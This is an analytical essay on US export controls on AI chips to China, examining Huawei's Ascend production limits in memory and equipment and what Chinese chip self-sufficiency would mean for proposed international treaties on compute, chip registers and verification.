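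If the stockpile in Hong Kong is as large as reported, Beijing has been turning away Nvidia chips equivalent to most of a year's output from Huawei, its leading chip company. Patel suggested to Huang that an Ascend does between a third and a half of the work of an H200. At that rate, replacing 600,000 H200s would take 1.2 to 1.8 million Ascends, or 80% to 120% of Huawei's output for 2026. Epoch AI rates the Ascend more highly, counting this year's 1.5 million as equal to 880,000 of Nvidia's H100s, which have the same processing power as the H200 but slower memory. On that basis, about one million Ascends would be enough, or eight months of production.

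At its annual conference in September, Huawei brought forward its chip plans, with the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, now due three quarters early. It also admitted that supply can't keep up with demand, according to Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*.

### Where production gets stuck

Huawei's engineers can design a competitive chip, but they have to design around what Chinese factories can make. This year's Ascend 950 has less processing power than last year's 910C. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the processor because defects spoil fewer small chips than large ones, which matters more now that production is moving to SMIC. TSMC made nearly three million Ascend processors for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, in breach of the controls, and many 910Cs contained them.

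SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC also needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Huawei Ascend chip, compared with roughly three for similar chips at TSMC. But the number of wafers is no longer the main limit on Ascend production. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC's advanced capacity would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027, and that Ascend production would need at most 20,000 a month.

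The main limit is high-bandwidth memory. Before the United States restricted HBM in December 2024, Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of it, enough for one to two million Ascends. Epoch AI expects that stock to run out this year, and its estimate of Huawei's 2026 production shows how the company is coping:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese |
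| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Only about one in six of Huawei's Ascend AI chips will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company yet makes HBM in volume, although CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, is having a record year in ordinary memory. Huawei hasn't said who makes the HBM it sells under its own name.

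Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei would produce about 1% as much compute as Nvidia through 2028 if it used only Chinese HBM. This slightly understates China's self-sufficiency because it excludes chips that don't use HBM, like the 950PR. Including those, about 990,000 of this year's Ascend chips could have Chinese memory. Each has roughly half the processing power of an H100, so together they equal about 2% of Nvidia's output.

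Equipment will hold China back for longer. SMIC has no EUV machines, so it prints its finest patterns in several passes with older ones, which takes longer and ruins more chips. Huawei leads a network of about two thousand companies trying to replace foreign suppliers, and around thirty organisations are working on advanced lithography, according to American Affairs. Epoch AI doubts that they will have a working substitute for the most advanced machines before 2030. Dutch as well as American controls created this obstacle. Crosignani and colleagues point out that for years after the first US restrictions, Chinese companies bought more from ASML, until the Dutch government limited those sales too.

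Huang's argument is strongest on software. Software improves when demanding customers use it, and the controls have sent Huawei such customers. Epoch AI thinks this could become a self-reinforcing cycle, much like the one Huang describes. For now, CANN is years behind CUDA, and Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes Chinese chip software as buggy and poorly documented. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, it never completed a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. But the cycle may have begun. The delivery company Meituan reports that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this is plausible.

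Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. That would be 14 to 20 times what Huawei makes now, though Nvidia's output in 2028 will probably be several times larger still.

### Is the shortage holding China back?

Defenders of the controls see all this as evidence of success. The Council on Foreign Relations argued that Huawei's weakness was a reason to keep the controls, and that three million H200s sold in 2026 would give China more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* makes the more modest case that controls can at best slow Chinese efforts, and that even this depends on preventing large-scale smuggling.

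Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, about a third of the country's compute, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Even so, China remains far behind the United States. It has received about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022, including its own chips, compared with 72% for the United States. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the largest American one.

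Chinese developers feel the shortage. According to the Council, DeepSeek has repeatedly named compute as its biggest constraint, most recently in a technical paper in December 2025. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reported that a month later other Chinese technology leaders publicly played down the idea that China was about to overtake the United States.

Yet China's AI models are very good. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates China "at parity" with the G7 countries and their partners in AI models, but judges the G7 group dominant in chips. Parity is a little generous, since the best Chinese models still trail the best public American ones by some months. But China has a seventh of America's supply of compute, and its models ought to be much further behind if compute decided everything.

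The small US lead in AI models doesn't support Huang's claim that China can manage without American chips, because Chinese developers still train on Nvidia hardware when they can get it. But it is a problem for defenders of the controls, who want to preserve a lead in AI and so far can show a large one only in chips. They can reply that the gap in models would have closed altogether without the controls, which is possible but can't be checked.

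The chip shortage may limit how many people can use Chinese models more than it limits how good those models are. Training a model takes a fixed amount of compute, while serving it takes more with every customer. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Low prices and free downloads explain some of that gap, so the shortage can't be the only cause.

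## What would a self-sufficient China mean for a treaty on computing power?

Most proposals for an international limit on AI compute depend on the same narrow supply chain as the US export controls. Governments could count the world's AI chips because few factories make them, and could supply or withhold chips because few countries sell them. If China made all its own AI chips, the other supplier countries would need Beijing's cooperation to count China's chips or cut off its supply.

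Huang and the trade bodies argue that the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency, though the evidence for this is mixed. They talk about markets, research budgets and American leadership, and don't seem to have applied the argument to treaties. Any conclusion about treaties is an inference from their case and depends on that claim.

### How treaty proposals use the supply chain

One of the most detailed drafts, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that wants to halt work on AI far more capable than people. It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban any training run of more than 10^24 floating-point operations (the basic calculations of AI), about a third of what DeepSeek used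 for its V3 model. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a declared site open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach the banned amount, so reaching it sooner would require a cluster large enough to fall under the inspection rules.

Inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory to the data centre, and production would stop at any factory they couldn't monitor. Members' requests to buy AI chips would be approved by default, while requests from countries outside the agreement for chips or chipmaking equipment would be denied by default. Scher and colleagues count the right to own and make chips as a reason to join.

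The draft restricts sales of chipmaking equipment more tightly than sales of chips, even between members. Each equipment sale would need the consent of both the United States and China, the first members of the coalition's Executive Council. They would weigh the risk that the buyer might divert the machines or leave the agreement. AI chips are useful for only a few years, but a factory can keep making them for many. Scher and colleagues are especially worried that a country might join, build a chip industry and then withdraw.

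*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes building on the existing export controls. An international agency would set safety rules for advanced AI, and a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would bar members from exporting large numbers of top chips to countries that didn't comply. The agreement would need the active participation of only five governments: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield thinks withholding chips would work because they go out of date too fast to be worth stockpiling.

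Belfield concedes that such a regime would encourage smuggling, AI methods that need less compute, and domestic supply chains. He replies that the export controls already create these incentives, and that most assessments put self-sufficiency "years if not decades away". Two years later, that still looks right for the most advanced equipment. But Belfield also expects the treaty institutions to take years or decades to build, so China might become self-sufficient before they could make use of its dependence.

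### Why chokepoints wear out

*Weaponized interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) describes how states exploit networks that run through a few central points, such as the SWIFT system that banks use to send payment messages. A state with authority over such a point can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off (the "chokepoint effect"). Treaty proposals rely on both, the first to track chips and the second to withhold them.

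Farrell and Newman also warned about overuse. States that have been targeted, or fear they will be, may try to leave the network or build their own, and the state at the centre then loses both powers. A Chinese developer that replaces its Nvidia chips with Huawei's escapes the American ban and also drops out of any register based on Nvidia's sales. Huang's argument is a commercial version of the same idea, concerned with losing developers rather than state power.

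A country has less reason to become self-sufficient when a supplier has only threatened to cut it off than when the supplier has done so. Washington has already carried out its threat, so a treaty would start with a chokepoint that China is working to get around. Beijing would also value a treaty's promise of chips less after Washington's reversals over the H20.

Weaker controls aren't necessarily better. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict controls speed up the rival's own innovation and buyers can evade very loose ones. The most effective controls lie in between, but the model can't show where the present ones fall.

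### How long would a cutoff take to work?

An invented example illustrates the effects of selling chips to a country that the seller may later want to pressure. Suppose AI chips last four years. An importing country makes 0.5 million a year and buys 1.5 million abroad, so it holds 8 million. Another country, which nobody will sell to, has built up its own industry and makes 1 million a year, so it holds 4 million.

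The suppliers then cut the importer off. Each year 2 million of its old chips wear out. What happens next depends on whether it can expand its own production:

| Years after the cutoff | Importer, still making 0.5 million a year | Importer, now making 1.5 million a year | Self-reliant country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 million | 8 million | 4 million |
| 1 | 6.5 million | 7.5 million | 4 million |
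| 2 | 5 million | 7 million | 4 million |
| 3 | 3.5 million | 6.5 million | 4 million |
| 4 | 2 million | 6 million | 4 million |

If the importer can't expand, it eventually loses three-quarters of its chips, so its suppliers can make a serious threat. They can't threaten the self-reliant country, which has no imports to lose. For a treaty-maker, this is the best argument for sales. But the importer has more chips than the self-reliant country until the third year, so the leverage comes too late if the next two years are the dangerous period, as some defenders of the controls believe.

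The table treats all chips as equal, but Belfield's point about stockpiles is that new chips are much better than old ones. Suppose every maker's chips doubled in power each year. A year after the cutoff, an importer that couldn't expand its own chip production would have 60% of the compute it would have had with imports, compared with 81% if chips never improved. Its total compute would still have grown by a fifth. A cutoff would make the importer fall behind in a race fairly soon, but would take much longer to bring its compute under a fixed limit.

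If the importer can triple its output as soon as the suppliers cut it off, it never has fewer than 6 million chips, and the threat of a cutoff is weak. So the leverage from selling chips depends on whether the buyer can make more of them itself, which depends largely on equipment.

### Why equipment matters more than chips

A country that buys 1.5 million chips gets compute for four years, while one that buys the machines to make that many each year gets new chips for as long as the machines run. Having the machines also makes it less vulnerable to a chip ban. The seller can still withhold spare parts and servicing, but that is a weaker threat than withholding the machines themselves.

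Ben Thompson also had a practical reason for calling it backwards to restrict chips while selling China the equipment to make them. He told Huang in a Stratechery interview that chips were much harder to track than the machines. An EUV machine is about the size of a bus and only one company sells them, whereas there are millions of AI chips and a smuggler can carry several in a suitcase.

Thompson was talking about American competitiveness, so applying his point to treaty design is again an inference. But Scher and colleagues also put equipment first, even though they want to stop the AI race that Huang wants America to win. Agreement between people with such different aims is better evidence than the industry's claims alone.

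The natural policy would be to sell China some chips and withhold the machines that make them. Washington has come close to this in 2026 by licensing the H200 while keeping its restrictions on equipment. But the plan works only if China wants the chips, a condition the worked example leaves out. Beijing has held back most of the H200s it could have had, and the US gains no leverage if China refuses to become dependent on its chips.

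Equipment controls also become less effective over time, because they give Chinese toolmakers guaranteed customers, just as chip controls do for Huawei. Huang told Patel that no bottleneck in the supply chain lasts more than two or three years, because "once you can build one, you can build ten". He was describing how fast existing suppliers can increase production when they have the orders, so his claim doesn't mean a treaty based on chokepoints would fail that soon. ASML already knows how to build an EUV machine, while China's toolmakers still have to make one that works reliably in a factory, which takes much longer.

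### What if China stays dependent, or doesn't?

If China still depends on foreign suppliers when negotiations begin, a treaty can offer it chips in return for accepting limits. The existing controls make that offer more valuable, which is a point in their favour, because a country that can already buy freely gains nothing from a promise of supply. China would want a guarantee that Washington couldn't stop deliveries over an unrelated dispute. The draft agreement lets China veto the coalition's decisions, but not a US withdrawal.

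A partly self-sufficient China could meet many of its own needs but would rely on foreign memory or chipmaking machines to expand its computing power quickly. China will most likely be in this position for the rest of the decade, given how far behind it is in equipment. The foreign suppliers' leverage would then depend on where the treaty sets its limit.

On the draft's assumptions, 1,000 H100s would reach the banned amount of training in about 12 days. Huawei's chips for this year have the processing power of about 880,000 H100s. China is therefore already self-sufficient against a limit this low, since it could break the draft's central rule with about a thousandth of Huawei's production this year, even if nobody sold it another chip. Scher and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, but it follows from their figures. Huang told Patel that China had passed the amount of compute needed for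 the dangerous models Patel had in mind, and the arithmetic supports him on this narrow point.

Denying a country chips would still limit how far it could get after breaking the rules, because training leading models and running them for millions of users takes far more chips than smaller projects do. Supply-chain controls could therefore help more in enforcing a treaty that restricted only the largest projects than one that set a very low limit on computing power.

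If China became fully self-sufficient, withholding chips or chipmaking machines would no longer work against it. It might still work against smaller states, which would be useful. Scher and colleagues think a pact between the United States and China alone would hold for perhaps a couple of years before the next country caught up. But China would also have to refuse to sell to those smaller states. Belfield names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as buyers that might resent his Secure Chips Agreement, and if a self-sufficient China stayed outside it, they could buy from Huawei. The agreement would therefore need China as well as the five governments he counts on.

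Full self-sufficiency would therefore do more damage to Belfield's plan than to the draft agreement, because other countries could not impose a treaty on a self-sufficient China. Belfield thought an agency made up of US allies was more likely than one that included China. Scher and colleagues make China a founder, so their agreement needs its consent from the start.

China might gain some leverage. Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* argues that China had a strong reason to leave Taiwan alone as long as it needed TSMC's chips. The bans have weakened that reason, while American AI companies still depend on Taiwan. In a negotiation with China, the United States might then have more to lose from an interruption in supply.

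### Checking chips that China makes itself

If a treaty can rely less on denying China chips, it has to rely more on verification, which self-sufficiency also makes harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) compares two ways of tracking chips. One is for inspectors to count them and install cameras, which is possible now but requires access to the buildings that house them. The other is for servers around the world to send signals to each chip and use the response delays to estimate its distance from each server, and so its rough location. This needs better security than today's chips have, because anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

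With either method, inspectors need to know which chips exist. Belfield suggests a register could begin with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. None of them is Chinese, so the register would miss Huawei chips made at SMIC. To include those chips, inspectors would need access to China's chip and memory factories.

The controls give the owners of those factories a reason to keep them hidden. Huawei doesn't say who makes its high-bandwidth memory, and any supplier it named might end up on an American blacklist. The controls may therefore be making the Chinese supply chain more secretive as well as larger. This argument appears in neither the industry's case nor the treaty proposals, and it is hard to test. If it is right, a treaty might have to offer Chinese suppliers protection from sanctions in return for letting inspectors in.

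Building the checks into the chips would take years. Ansari reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty most needs, such as meters that count a chip's calculations, are the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread. If work started now, they would be widespread between 2032 and 2034. By then China may no longer need foreign chips, in which case the countries that supply them could not make it adopt the meters.

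It also matters who makes the meters. Ansari thinks a government could open up and alter a few chips but not thousands, so the greater danger is a hidden change at the factory that affects a whole production run. A self-sufficient China would own the factories that made its meters. The United States would have to trust those meters or send people to inspect how they were made, and China would have the same problem with American ones.

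SIA opposed even the simplest form of tracking when it came out against the Chip Security Act, the bill on tracking exported chips, in March 2026. Its usual objection to unilateral rules is reasonable here, since foreign buyers may well avoid chips that only American companies have to track. But the objection would be much weaker against a treaty that made Huawei track its chips too.

When Patel compared compute to enriched uranium, Huang rejected the analogy, saying "it's a chip that they [the Chinese] can make themselves". This is the closest he has come to applying his argument to arms control. If he is right, an agreement has to rest on China's consent, though he didn't say so. To deal with AI-assisted cyberattacks, he called for talks with researchers, China and all other countries about how people use the technology. He didn't propose a limit on compute or any form of inspection.

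An agreement on uses would suit Nvidia, since it would not restrict how many chips anyone could buy. But it would be harder to check than a limit on training. Scher and colleagues point out that inspectors can tell whether someone is training a new model much more easily than whether someone is using an existing one for a forbidden purpose. Huang's approach would probably need more intrusive monitoring, and China would have to agree to that as well.
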